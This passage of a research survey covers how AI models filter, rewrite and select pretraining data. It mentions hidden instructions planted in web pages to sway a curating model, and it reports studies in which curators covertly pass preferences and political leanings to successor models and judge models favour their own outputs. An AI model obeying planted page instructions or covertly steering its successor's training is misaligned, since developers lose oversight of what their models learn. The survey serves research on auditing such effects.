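or about 170 trillion. Mohri and colleagues also made the estimate another way, assuming 600 training tokens per parameter. That gives a similar budget but implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters that makes more than 40 passes. Both are a long way from the experiments, whose largest pool was 24,000 times smaller than the full one. And since the larger pools were compared only with RefinedWeb, the estimate doesn't say when an unfiltered web would beat DCLM's or FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

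The experiments have other limits. They mainly measured loss, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that loss and test accuracy don't always improve together. Mohri and colleagues also ran three simple question-answering tests and saw roughly the same trends, but with much more noise. They didn't train the models to act as assistants or test whether unfiltered text makes a model more toxic or more willing to help with something dangerous.

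False statements are another concern. Mohri and colleagues expect a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn it. In a simple model they analyse, the probability of the right answer is the share of relevant documents that give it, so a filter helps if it keeps a larger share of the correct documents than of the incorrect ones. If half the documents are correct, a filter that keeps 20% of the correct ones and 10% of the rest raises the probability of a right answer from 50% to 67%. If 90% are already correct, the same filter raises it only from 90% to 95%. Mohri and colleagues also had a language model check web pages matched by keyword to exam questions in four subjects, and pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. However, subjects such as astronomy and medical genetics are fairly uncontroversial, and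 the result might differ for vaccines or elections.

Quality classifiers still help in ordinary training runs. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens from FineWeb2, a multilingual dataset already cleaned by simple rules. Their best filter raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 38.6% in Spanish and from 40.2% to 42.4% in Chinese. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, some models of the same size did best on unfiltered data. The difference is that Turki and colleagues had plenty of text for the length of their runs, so filtering seldom forced them to repeat much of it.

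Their work also adds to the doubts about what these classifiers measure. A classifier trained only on Nordic languages chose French text about as well as one trained on French, and the language model trained on its choices had slightly higher average accuracy. The classifier may have learned something general about good writing, or it may have learned the formatting that the good examples share across languages. Turki and colleagues say they can't tell which.

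### Scores that didn't help at all

A filter can also fail when the training run isn't long. FineVision is a collection of 24 million examples for teaching models to answer questions about images. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) had language models grade every question and answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria: formatting, relevance, how much the question depends on the image, and how well the image supports the answer. Training only on examples that scored above various thresholds generally didn't help, and when they required high scores on all four criteria at once, the full dataset gave the best result.

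Their grades suggest why. More than 97% of the examples scored 4 or 5 for formatting, and more than 85% did so for relevance, so filtering on those two scores would remove little. The two image scores tended to move in opposite directions, so a filter that required high scores on both would mostly select for certain types of task. Mathematics examples scored lower on all four measures, so a strict filter would remove many of the examples a model needs to learn mathematics.

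Wiedmann and colleagues limit their conclusion to these scores and note that other teams have improved image-question data with more targeted methods. FineVision also started from more than 200 datasets that other people had already built for training, not from raw web pages. If quality filters help mostly by removing junk, they were less likely to help here.

### Is filter bias a product of limited compute?

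Limited compute gives developers a reason to filter strictly, and a strict filter turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in pass rates. This would happen, for example, with two groups of web pages whose scores follow bell curves of the same width, if group B's average were a fifth of a standard deviation below group A's.

| Group A pass rate | Group B pass rate | A's advantage |
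|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 44% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 19% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 5% |

The scores are equally biased in every row, but the bias does much less damage when a developer keeps nine pages in ten than when they keep one in ten, and it does none when they keep everything. So if longer training runs make looser filters worthwhile, exclusion amplification should shrink even if nobody fixes the classifier.

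But compute affects only how much a developer removes. The examples of good text or the grading prompt determine which pages the filter removes, and a developer on a small budget could choose a different standard or set aside a share of the data for text that scores badly. Developers who build small models to run cheaply may also have reason to filter strictly for a long time, even if computing power becomes plentiful. The 15-million-parameter model in Mohri and colleagues' experiments seemed to need filtering however long it trained, though it is far smaller than the models people use.

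The groups who lose most from filtering also might not gain most from its removal. Mohri and colleagues averaged their results over three kinds of fairly standard text. Repeating their comparison on tweets in African American English would test this directly. The FineWeb team's results suggest that the less filtered model would do better on those tweets, as it did on 4chan and Gab. A developer who wants the improvement on African American English without the improvement on 4chan and Gab needs a separate filter for harmful text, and that filter can have its own biases.

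## Language models that rewrite web pages into training text

A quality classifier can only keep or discard a web page. Many pages contain a good explanation that is surrounded by menus and cookie notices, or written so badly that the classifier gives the whole page a low score. A language model can extract the explanation or reword it, and several teams now use language models to produce training text. This keeps much more of the web than a strict classifier does, but it also means that a model can change what its successor is trained on even when no documents are removed.

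Developers have a strong incentive to improve their data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public model designs and web datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data improvements include wider crawls as well as better filtering. The biggest runs were about 50 million times smaller than today's largest, so the ratio may differ for leading models.

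### How generative curation works

In the usual pipeline, a program strips out a page's HTML and tries to find the main text, and then rules and classifiers decide whether to keep it. Su and colleagues got about 29% more text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly just by switching extraction programs on the same set of pages.

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both stages with one language model. The model receives a page's raw HTML and a written specification of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or discards it.

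On a fixed pool of Common Crawl pages, generative curation produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as the pipeline behind Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's web dataset. The first ratio is large mainly because DCLM's pipeline keeps so few tokens. Its full filter kept 2.1% of the tokens in Mohri and colleagues' sample. The two experiments used different pools, but if DCLM's pipeline kept a similar share here, generative curation produced a little over a quarter as many tokens as the pool contained.

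Liang then trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and measured them in bits per byte, which is how many bits a model needs on average to encode each byte of a test text:

$$\text{bits per byte}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t}\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $B$ is the length of the text in bytes and $p$ is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A model that scores 0.80 needs 800 bits to encode a 1,000-byte paragraph. The models trained on generatively curated text scored up to 12.9% lower than those trained on the two older datasets. A reduction of 12.9% would bring 800 bits down to about 697.

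Some of that gain probably comes from quantity, since a successor trained on the larger dataset has to repeat less of it. In addition, bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, so training on fluent but false text may not hurt the score much.

Running a large language model over billions of pages takes a lot of compute. Liang therefore trained a cascade of three small models to imitate the curator: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters, and a version of the language model BERT with 68 million. In a typical cascade, the fastest model processes every page and the slower ones process only what it passes on. FastText and BERT label text rather than write it, so this cascade probably copies passages from a page where the large model could have reworded them. If so, it is less likely than the curator to introduce invented facts.

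The cascade agreed with the curator on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page. It also lowered the best score by a further 5.3–9.1% for the two larger models. This improvement probably arises because the cascade can process many more pages, which gives the successor more fresh text. The cascade is unlikely to judge pages better than the curator it imitates.

Liang used the method to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, and released the code and models. Atlantic-CC is 2.7 times the size of Nemotron-CC, but the method yields only 1.3 times as much text from the same pages, so much of the difference probably comes from covering more of the web.

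*ReScraper* (2026) describes a similar curator, a single model with 0.6 billion parameters that learned from the outputs of three teacher models and cleans a whole page in one pass. A model with 2.8 billion parameters did 3.8% better when trained on its text than when trained on the strongest alternative, so here too a small model curated text well enough to train a larger one. The researchers hope that each generation of models will eventually curate the pretraining data for the next.

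### What a written specification settles

DCLM's classifier learned its standard from examples, and nobody had to write down what those examples had in common. In generative curation, the standard is written down, so a critic can check whether it includes an instruction to keep personal stories and object if it doesn't.

The standard is also easier to change. The developer edits a paragraph of the specification, then retrains any small models that imitate the curator. Xu and colleagues point out that training a conventional scorer on a new criterion first requires new annotations, usually from a language model.

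A written specification still leaves much to the model. Suppose a specification calls for "informative text" and excludes "boilerplate". On a recipe page, the result depends on whether the model treats the cook's story about her grandmother as informative, and a reader's comment that the oven temperature is wrong as boilerplate. The specification's author may not have considered either case. FineWeb-Edu's grading prompt left similar gaps, but the model there only assigned a grade from 0 to 5, while a model that rewrites pages also determines what remains of them.

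A developer could find some of these gaps by giving two different models the same specification and reading the pages they treat differently. Agreement between the models would be weaker evidence that there is no gap, because models with similar training can miss the same things.

Web pages can also contain text aimed at the model curating them, such as a hidden instruction for any AI system to treat the page as excellent. Site owners already write alt-text to rank higher in search results, so some would surely try this if they wanted their pages in training data. The model's specification can include an instruction to ignore such text, but only testing would show whether the model follows it.

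### What 94.6% agreement can hide

The effect of the remaining 5.4% depends on which pages it covers. In a hypothetical pool of a million pages, 80,000 are forum threads. The curator keeps 500,000 pages, including 60,000 of the threads. The cascade's decisions differ from the curator's on 54,000 pages.

In the first case, the disagreements are spread evenly across all kinds of page, and the cascade wrongly keeps as many pages as it wrongly discards. Among forum threads, it makes 2,160 errors of each kind. In the second case, all 54,000 disagreements are forum threads that the curator kept and the cascade discarded, perhaps because the small models can't follow a conversation between several people.

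| | Curator | Cascade, scattered errors | Cascade, concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum threads kept | 60,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| All pages kept | 500,000 | 500,000 | 446,000 |
| Forum share of the dataset | 12% | 12% | 1.3% |
| Agreement with the curator | | 94.6% | 94.6% |

If the errors are concentrated in forum threads, the pass rate for threads falls from 75% to 7.5%, and a successor model loses nine tenths of the threads it should have been trained on. The headline figure is the same when the errors are scattered, but the successor then loses only some good threads and is still trained on thousands like them.

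The figure also depends on how much the curator rejects. If the curator rejected nine pages in ten, a program that rejected everything would agree with it 90% of the time. As with FineWeb-Edu's small grader, a mistake copied from the large model counts as agreement.

Because Liang released the models, outsiders can check for errors concentrated in particular kinds of pages. They could sort pages by type, language and country, run both curators on a sample from each group, and compare the decisions. With 1,000 pages of one type, a disagreement rate near 5.4% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a failure like the one in the table would be obvious. The check works only if someone sorts by the type of page where the errors are concentrated.

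### How Nemotron-CC rewrites pages

Nemotron-CC explicitly uses a language model to reword web pages, on a very large scale. Su and colleagues first used three quality classifiers to sort English pages into five levels. They then had Mistral NeMo, a language model with 12 billion parameters, rewrite pages from the top and bottom levels. They did not rewrite the three middle levels because they lacked the time and computing power.

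They had a language model rewrite the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise and errors, which turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. For the best pages, they wanted more text without exact repetition, so they asked for Wikipedia-style versions, questions and answers, short summaries, extracted knowledge and lists of facts. This turned 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion.

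The finished dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which the model wrote 1.9 trillion. The other 4.4 trillion are original text, including that of the low-quality pages. The release labels the two kinds separately, so anyone who distrusts the rewrites can leave them out.

To test the rewrites of low-quality pages, the team trained one 8-billion-parameter model on a mix that included the original pages and another on a mix with those pages rephrased. With the rephrased pages, the average score over ten tests rose from 52.5 to 54.0, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues suggest that rewriting may cause drops like this by introducing misinformation, but they left the question for later work. Because there was only one training run per mix, the drop could also be due to chance.

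They asked the rewriter to preserve facts and details such as numbers, but they acknowledge in their list of limitations that they didn't verify the rewrites' factual accuracy or their fidelity to the originals. Nobody has published the real error rate, but if the rewriter introduced one error per 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words), it would put about 190 million errors into the dataset.

### Changing a page without removing it

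Rewriting can distort a page in ways that counting documents can't detect. For example, a rewrite of this invented forum post could be fluent and close to the original but still change its meaning: "Two of us in the support group got rashes on the new tablets. The clinic swears it's a coincidence."

| Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|
| "The new tablets gave two members of a support group rashes." | A suspicion has become a fact |
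| "Two members of a support group reported rashes while taking the tablets. Their clinic considers this a coincidence." | The writer's distrust of the clinic has gone |
| "According to one clinic, there is no link between the tablets and rashes." | Only the clinic's view remains |

An audit like Hong and colleagues' would count the post as kept in all three cases. Someone has to compare the rewrite with the original to catch the change, so the developer has to store both or at least record which page each rewrite came from.

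Some changes of tone are deliberate. Encyclopedias are impersonal, so a rewriter that follows the Wikipedia prompt will remove jokes, anger and first-person stories even when it gets every fact right. Nemotron-CC uses only this prompt to rewrite its worst-rated pages. Given the bias towards Wikipedia's style that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found, informal writers may be especially likely to have their pages reworded. The same bias makes a higher quality score after rewriting poor evidence that the text has improved.

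Rewriting can also lose detail. Su and colleagues noticed that the model oversimplified more when they gave it longer passages, so they cut documents into short segments, with a limit of 512 tokens, including the instructions, for Wikipedia-style rewrites. Any line too long for a segment was dropped.

Researchers have started to examine rewrites more closely. *RePro* (2025) trains a rewriter to be faithful to its source. The paper also gives a language model pairs of original and rewritten text and asks for a list of the main changes, each as a verb and a noun, such as "removing ads". This is a good way to find out what a rewriter usually does, but it is too coarse to catch the changes in the table above, all of which could appear on such a list as "clarifying content".

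Similarity scores have a different weakness. An appendix to *Recycling the Web* includes a page whose rewrite shares little of its meaning. The original is spam, a string of random words mixed with phrases like "insert excel into onenote". Such a page has no meaning to preserve, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a bad rewrite, and any sensible article produced from it must come mostly from the rewriter's own knowledge. A rewrite of the tablets example, by contrast, could turn a suspicion into a fact and still score as very similar.

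None of these measurements covers viewpoint. A direct test would have a model rewrite pages that argue for opposing positions. Readers would then identify each author's position and how strongly the author holds it, without knowing whether they are reading the original or the rewrite.

### Autodata writes new questions

A rewrite at least has an original to compare it with. *Autodata*, a 2026 paper by Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta, describes an AI agent that creates new training questions from documents. One experiment started from more than 10,000 computer science papers.

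For each paper, the agent has a language model write a question, a reference answer and a marking scheme. A weak model with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion each try the question three times, and a judge marks their answers. The agent accepts the question only if the strong model averages at least 0.65, the weak one averages below 0.5, and the gap is at least 0.2. If the question fails, the agent explains what went wrong and prompts the language model for a question from another angle.

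An accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average. In 80% of the failed rounds, the question was too easy for the weak model. First attempts tended to ask for a general summary of the paper, and later ones asked about numerical results or particular steps in an algorithm. The rule therefore affected the questions' content as well as their difficulty, because questions about details separate the two models better than questions about a paper's main point.

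The agent produced about 2,800 accepted questions, and a final quality check cut these to 1,300. The team then trained the weak model on these questions with reinforcement learning, and trained another copy on 1,300 questions from a simpler method that wrote each question in a single attempt.

| Weak model's average score | Test of simpler questions | Test of agent's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.630 | 0.366 |
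| Trained on simpler questions | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Trained on agent's questions | 0.774 | 0.632 |

The agent's questions gave better results on both tests. But one model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions and marking schemes, supplied the reward during training, and graded the final tests. If its grading favors a certain kind of answer, the weak model could learn to give that kind of answer and score well. This applies to both sets of questions, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret. In a second experiment, on legal reasoning, the team used a benchmark built by other researchers and again reported better results than with the simpler method.

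That legal experiment also shows why developers might let a model make more of the decision. The first legal questions were too hard for the weak model, which often scored zero. The reinforcement learning method compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing when all of them fail. The fixed rule from the computer science experiment would still have accepted most of these questions, because the gap between the two models was large.

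The team replaced the fixed rule with a judge that decides case by case from the pattern of answers. The weak model's average rose from 0.159 to 0.283, which left it more to learn from. The judge gives written reasons for its verdict, but nobody can work out in advance what it will accept, whereas anyone can check a question against the fixed rule with a calculator.

### What developers have disclosed

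NVIDIA's disclosures about rewriting are unusually detailed. Su and colleagues name the rewriting model, print its prompts and give the amount of text each prompt produced. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation* explains how outsiders can run the pipeline and links to a second version of the dataset. NVIDIA's *Synthetic Data Generation* lists turning low-quality text into "higher-quality Wikipedia-style prose" as an ordinary use of the company's software.

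NVIDIA also used its own language model, Nemotron-340B, to grade pages for one of its classifiers. The team left FineWeb-Edu's classifier out of the final mix because it was trained on grades from Meta's Llama 3, which raised a licensing problem. Developers therefore sometimes have a legal reason to record which model judged their data, apart from any concern about inherited bias.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, also describes using language models to prepare training data, but gives less detail about the effects. The data is for midtraining, a stage between broad pretraining and assistant training. Language models clean up source material and rewrite it into various formats, and others help check the results. The pipeline then accepts each example, drops it or sends it back for repair, with a limit on retries.

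Research papers from large companies are weaker evidence about their products. In *Autodata*, Kulikov and colleagues write that gains in AI increasingly come from synthetic data "created by the model itself". They are describing the field, and their own main experiments used Kimi and Qwen models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The paper shows what Meta's researchers can do but doesn't establish how Meta trains its products. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) propose using models to turn user-generated content with private or otherwise risky material into usable training data. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, but publishing a method doesn't show that Google used it to train Gemini.

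Leading developers probably use models to prepare much of their training data, because the methods are public, they improve results, and these companies have the most computing power to run them. But we can't infer from this how much of the text models have rewritten or what instructions they were given. Nor could we learn this from a system card that only lists "synthetic data" among its sources. Even Nemotron-CC, which reports both, doesn't measure how faithful the rewrites are.

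Curators can keep better records. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that logs every decision about each training example and gives a reason for each rejection. The Marin project, which trains language models in the open, publishes its list of sources, its processing code and the results of about 1,000 small training runs it used to choose its data mix (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). But most of Marin's text comes from datasets by a few other open-source labs. If one of those labs didn't record what a model had rewritten, Marin can't recover that information from the finished text.

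## Whether selection alone passes on the curator's preferences

A model that rewrites web pages can leave its own habits in the text. A model that only selects existing items has fewer ways to influence its successor, and in the cases so far the harm came from what it removed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether selection can pass on a curator's preferences even when the training set loses no photographs or captions. Their curators chose between nearly identical copies of each photograph. The successors still shifted towards the curators' favourite animal, though in most of them the shift was too small to change many answers.

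The experiment extends earlier work on "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original finding that a model obsessed with cats can pass on its obsession to another model trained only on number sequences the first one generated. In that work the first model writes the training data, whereas Kim and colleagues' curators only select it.

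### How the curators chose

Kim and colleagues took an open model that reads both images and text, and fine-tuned four copies of it on 4,096 short text conversations about eight animals in which the answer was always "owl". They trained four neutral curators on conversations in which each of the eight animals was the answer equally often. They trained four more neutral curators the same way, but with different random seeds, to measure how much two neutral groups differ by chance.

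The curators then worked through 8,000 photographs with captions written by people. The team had screened out pictures of owls. For each photograph, a program made eight variants by trimming up to 2% off each edge, changing the brightness, contrast and colour by up to 3%, and saving the file at slightly different levels of compression. Each curator looked at a variant and assigned a probability to every token of the human caption. The score of variant $v$ was

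$$s(v)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_m(c_t\mid v,\,c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the caption and $p_m(c_t)$ is the probability that curator $m$ gives to token $t$. The variant with the highest score went into the training set. The curators' only instruction was to describe the image in a sentence, so nothing in the scoring mentioned owls.

The owl curators and the neutral curators often picked the same file. They disagreed on about 1,800 of the 8,000 photographs with LLaVA-1.5 as the underlying model, and on about 3,950 with Gemma 4.

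The students were fresh copies of the same starting model that had never seen the owl conversations. Some trained on the owl curators' picks and others on the neutral curators' picks, with the same captions in the same order. The team then asked each student 128 questions without any image, such as which of the eight animals it would choose to guard an imaginary castle. They measured how much more likely the student found "owl" than the average alternative:

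$$r=\log\frac{p(\text{owl})}{\text{average probability of the other seven}}$$

The transfer is the owl-curated student's average $r$ minus the neutral student's. A transfer of 0.362, for example, multiplies the ratio inside the logarithm by $e^{0.362}\approx1.44$.

### How much the students shifted

The team ran the whole procedure three times per model, with new curators but the same photographs. All four models met the criteria for transfer, which required the shift to appear in all three runs, average at least twice the gap between neutral students, and be larger for owls than for any other animal. The students also had to remain reasonably good at answering questions about images.

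| Model | Shift towards "owl" | Gap between neutral students | Owl answers, neutral picks | Owl answers, owl curators' picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.198 | 0.032 | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.362 | 0.008 | 28.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.326 | 0.100 | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Only Qwen3-VL's answers changed much. The other three models gave between two and five more owl answers out of 384. Preferences for camels and oak trees also transferred in three of the models, and so did a preference for Ronald Reagan among eight US presidents. Reagan's share of Qwen3-VL's answers rose from 4.2% to 7.8%. Gemma 4 shifted further towards Reagan in probability but never gave that answer, because Lincoln was still much more probable.

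When asked to name an animal without a list to choose from, students trained on owl-curated data did not consistently say "owl" more often. The Qwen3-VL students said it slightly less often.

The shift within the list seems to come from the curators' choices. Kim and colleagues trained other students on sets in which they replaced the owl curators' picks with the same number of randomly chosen photographs. The owl-curated student leaned further towards owls in 235 of 240 comparisons. Qwen3-VL showed the effect again, at 0.417, with new photographs and new curators.

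Nobody knows what in the images carries the preference. Qwen3-VL's owl curators tended to pick slightly more compressed files, but training on random picks with exactly the same mix of compression levels produced no shift. One plausible explanation is that owl training changes a curator's weights, which slightly affects every caption score. The picks then contain a trace of that change, and training on them nudges a student with the same starting weights in a similar direction. This can't be the full explanation, because a calculation of that first nudge also predicted a shift in a larger LLaVA model, which didn't shift.

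### Why counting wouldn't reveal it

Hong and colleagues could audit CLIP filtering by counting which captions and faces survived. The same audit would find no difference between groups here, because every photograph and caption survives. Looking at the pictures would probably not help either, because the variants of a photograph had an average cosine similarity of 0.974 in CLIP's embedding space, although the team didn't test whether people could tell them apart. Simple classifiers correctly identified which curators had picked an image about half the time for LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 4, and at most 59.7% of the time for Qwen3-VL.

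The comparison that revealed the effects of DALL·E 2's filters would work here, because it tests trained models. But a developer would need a neutral curator to compare against, and would have to think of testing for the specific preference, such as a fondness for owls.

Selection still passes on preferences much more weakly than writing captions does. Kim and colleagues also had owl curators write captions for a new set of images, and threw out any image whose captions named one of the eight animals. Students trained on these captions shifted by 1.6 in LLaVA-1.5, 3.5 in Qwen2.5-VL and 22.1 in Qwen3-VL. Those shifts are at least 17 times as large as the ones from selection, though some captions may have hinted at owls without naming them. Students that had picked up the preference from selected images could also pass it on by writing captions, but only Qwen3-VL did so reliably. None of the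 models clearly passed it on through a second round of image selection.

### Curators with a weaker preference

The owl curators were an extreme case, since every answer in their training was "owl". Kim and colleagues therefore trained another group on conversations in which only half the answers were "owl". These curators still said "owl" every time in a test, but their preference, measured in probabilities, was only 5–8% as strong as the first group's.

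| Model | Student shift, all-owl curators | Student shift, half-owl curators |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.389 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.153 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.337 | −0.023 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.100 | 0.008 |

None of the half-owl results passed the team's test. The test was strict enough that the all-owl curators would also have failed it in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, so failing it doesn't rule out a small effect. In Qwen3-VL, the shift was positive in all twelve comparisons. For the other models, the safest reading is that a weaker preference transfers weakly or not at all.

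Both groups got their preference from training designed to instil it, and the paper states that "naturally arising biases remain untested." A developer's curator is more likely to have a mild, unintended preference. The half-owl results give some reason to expect that image selection would pass on little of such a preference.

### Labels that carry political and religious leanings

Labelling falls between selecting and rewriting, because the curator writes the answers but not the questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary task answers can carry opinions. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, divided by political party, education or religion, gave different majority answers. They then trained pairs of teacher models based on Llama-3.1-8B, so that one teacher in each pair mostly gave one group's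 answers and the other mostly gave the opposing group's.

Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard test sets, which cover common-sense puzzles, academic subjects and school mathematics. None of these tasks asks for an opinion on the survey topics. Smaller student models trained on the answers and then took the survey. Liu and colleagues scored each student by its agreement with the first group:

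$$\text{agreement}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of survey questions on which the student matches each group's majority. If one student matches Democrats on 60 questions and Republicans on 40, and its counterpart matches them on 45 and 55, their scores are 0.60 and 0.45, a gap of 0.15. (These numbers are invented.)

The gap pointed towards the teachers' leanings for every division of people, every test set, every student model and every way of training the teachers. It also appeared on survey questions that the teachers' opinion training had not covered. Even answers to mathematics problems carried some of the leaning. The gaps were largest for religion and smallest in the student from the Qwen family.

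This is closer to normal practice than choosing between copies of a photograph, because developers often train small models on a larger model's answers. But these teachers, like the owl curators, had been deliberately trained to take sides. The gap is also between students of two opposed teachers, so it doesn't show how much either student differs from one taught by a neutral teacher.

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove leanings from models that had learned them directly from survey answers. A second round of supervised fine-tuning worked for all eleven starting models when the new examples were close to evenly balanced. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left most of the leaning in place when the examples were balanced. A strongly one-sided model needed a clear majority of examples from the opposing group. The team didn't try either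 method on student models that had picked up a leaning from task answers. A developer would also have to discover the leaning before trying to remove it.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

A model may favour its own answers even without special training. This more familiar kind of preference can affect selection when developers have a model choose the better of two answers, as they often do.

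*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 20 models favor their own answers, using 100 prompts. Two other models graded all the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared only answers whose grades were within 0.25 points of each other. Each judge saw its own answer next to another model's, then saw the pair again in the opposite order. The researchers counted a win for the judge's own answer only if the judge chose it both times.

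Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time. Each judge's baseline was how often it consistently chose a given answer when other models had written both, which was 43% for LongCat and 42% for Claude. Compared with their baselines, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. More capable models weren't reliably less biased.

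The baseline used by Yang and colleagues doesn't remove general style preferences, although they say it does. It includes every pair of other models' answers in both orders, so it equals half the rate of consistent verdicts, whatever style the judge prefers. A judge that prefers and writes long answers would still appear to favour itself. This hardly matters for training data, since the judge would select text like its own whether it favoured itself or just that style. Making judges compare accuracy, clarity and three other qualities separately reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among the models that had shown a large bias.

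A judge can also fail to recognise that another model's answer is better. In *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis*, Luthra, Jain and colleagues (2026) had three small models sort emails into phishing, spam and harmless. Each then chose between its own label and one from a larger, more accurate model. Among verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the labels was swapped, 78% favoured the small model's own label. When at least one label was right, the small model picked correctly only 25% of the time.

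The small models may have scored below chance without recognising their own work. The larger model was usually right when the two disagreed, so a small model that repeated its original decision would usually be wrong. The figure comes from one task and from old models such as GPT-4.1 nano, so today's strongest curators may do much better. But any curator will struggle to filter out mistakes that it would make itself, which is a concern when one model writes the questions, supplies the reward and grades the result, as Kimi-K2.6 did in Autodata.

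### Is this an artifact of one training method?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can use. In the number-sequence experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered "cat" 9.5% of the time before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored cats, the rate was 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.4% at rank 128. The rates for other animals peaked at other ranks. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, did not transfer the preference.

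The effect also depended on the system prompt. The rank-8 student, which trained with a prompt that called it Qwen, answered "cat" 39.0% of the time with that prompt but only 1.0% of the time with one that called it ChatGPT. The researchers recovered most of the effect by switching on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

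The title's claim about LoRA is too strong. Nief and colleagues list a single learning rate, which may suit some ranks and not others. Kim and colleagues cite a later experiment that produced transfer across LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. They also fully fine-tuned the language model in LLaVA-1.5 students, freezing only the image encoder, and the owl and camel preferences still transferred. The evidence of fragility holds up better, and it fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the preference for owls didn't show up when they stopped listing the options.

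Studies also disagree about whether teacher and student need the same starting model. Anthropic reports that animal preferences didn't reliably pass through numbers between models with different starting points. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. Kim and colleagues tried four pairings of different models and found no transfer, even from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to the 13-billion-parameter one. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that positive feelings about New York City, Stalin and other subjects passed between model families through normal-looking text. Two of Liu and colleagues' three student models also came from different families than their Llama teachers.

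Preferences may pass between models by two routes, which could explain these results. Numbers and image choices could carry quirks of particular weights that only a closely related model picks up, while written text could carry faint cues of tone or meaning that any model can learn. Mathematics answers and multiple-choice labels are harder to explain this way because they leave so little room for tone.

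### How close this comes to real pipelines

Kim and colleagues' scoring rule is realistic because it measures how well a caption fits a picture, as CLIP filtering does, and they did not ask the curators to look for owls. Small developers often use LoRA, and companies often build several models from the same starting checkpoint. The closest real case would be a company that fine-tunes one copy of a model, uses it to choose training examples, and trains another copy on them.

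CLIP filtering is a poor match because the successors in DataComp trained from scratch, so they didn't share their curator's starting weights. When a curator and student do share a starting model, there is less reason to worry about ordinary biases. The student already has any bias in that model before training begins, so selection could only pass on something the curator learned afterwards.

The size of the shift also depends on scale, dilution and repetition. The experiment used 8,000 photographs, while DataComp's pool has 12.8 billion pairs. Mixing the curated pairs with an equal number of uncurated ones reduced the shift in LLaVA-1.5 from 0.109 to 0.050, which no longer passed the test. Repetition increased the shift. With 16,000 pairs, training Qwen3-VL for four times as long raised it from 0.228 to 0.826. When the same longer training used 40,000 pairs, the model saw each pair less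 often and the shift was only 0.380. The experiment is therefore more like fine-tuning on a small dataset that the model sees many times than training on a huge one that it sees once or twice.

Real near-duplicates also don't come in sets of exactly eight, and deduplication methods such as SemDeDup don't use caption likelihood to choose which copy to keep. Kim and colleagues don't claim that random selection is a general remedy. But where the copies are interchangeable, choosing one at random loses almost nothing, and the choice can't depend on the curator's preferences.

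## Filters that remove dangerous text before pretraining

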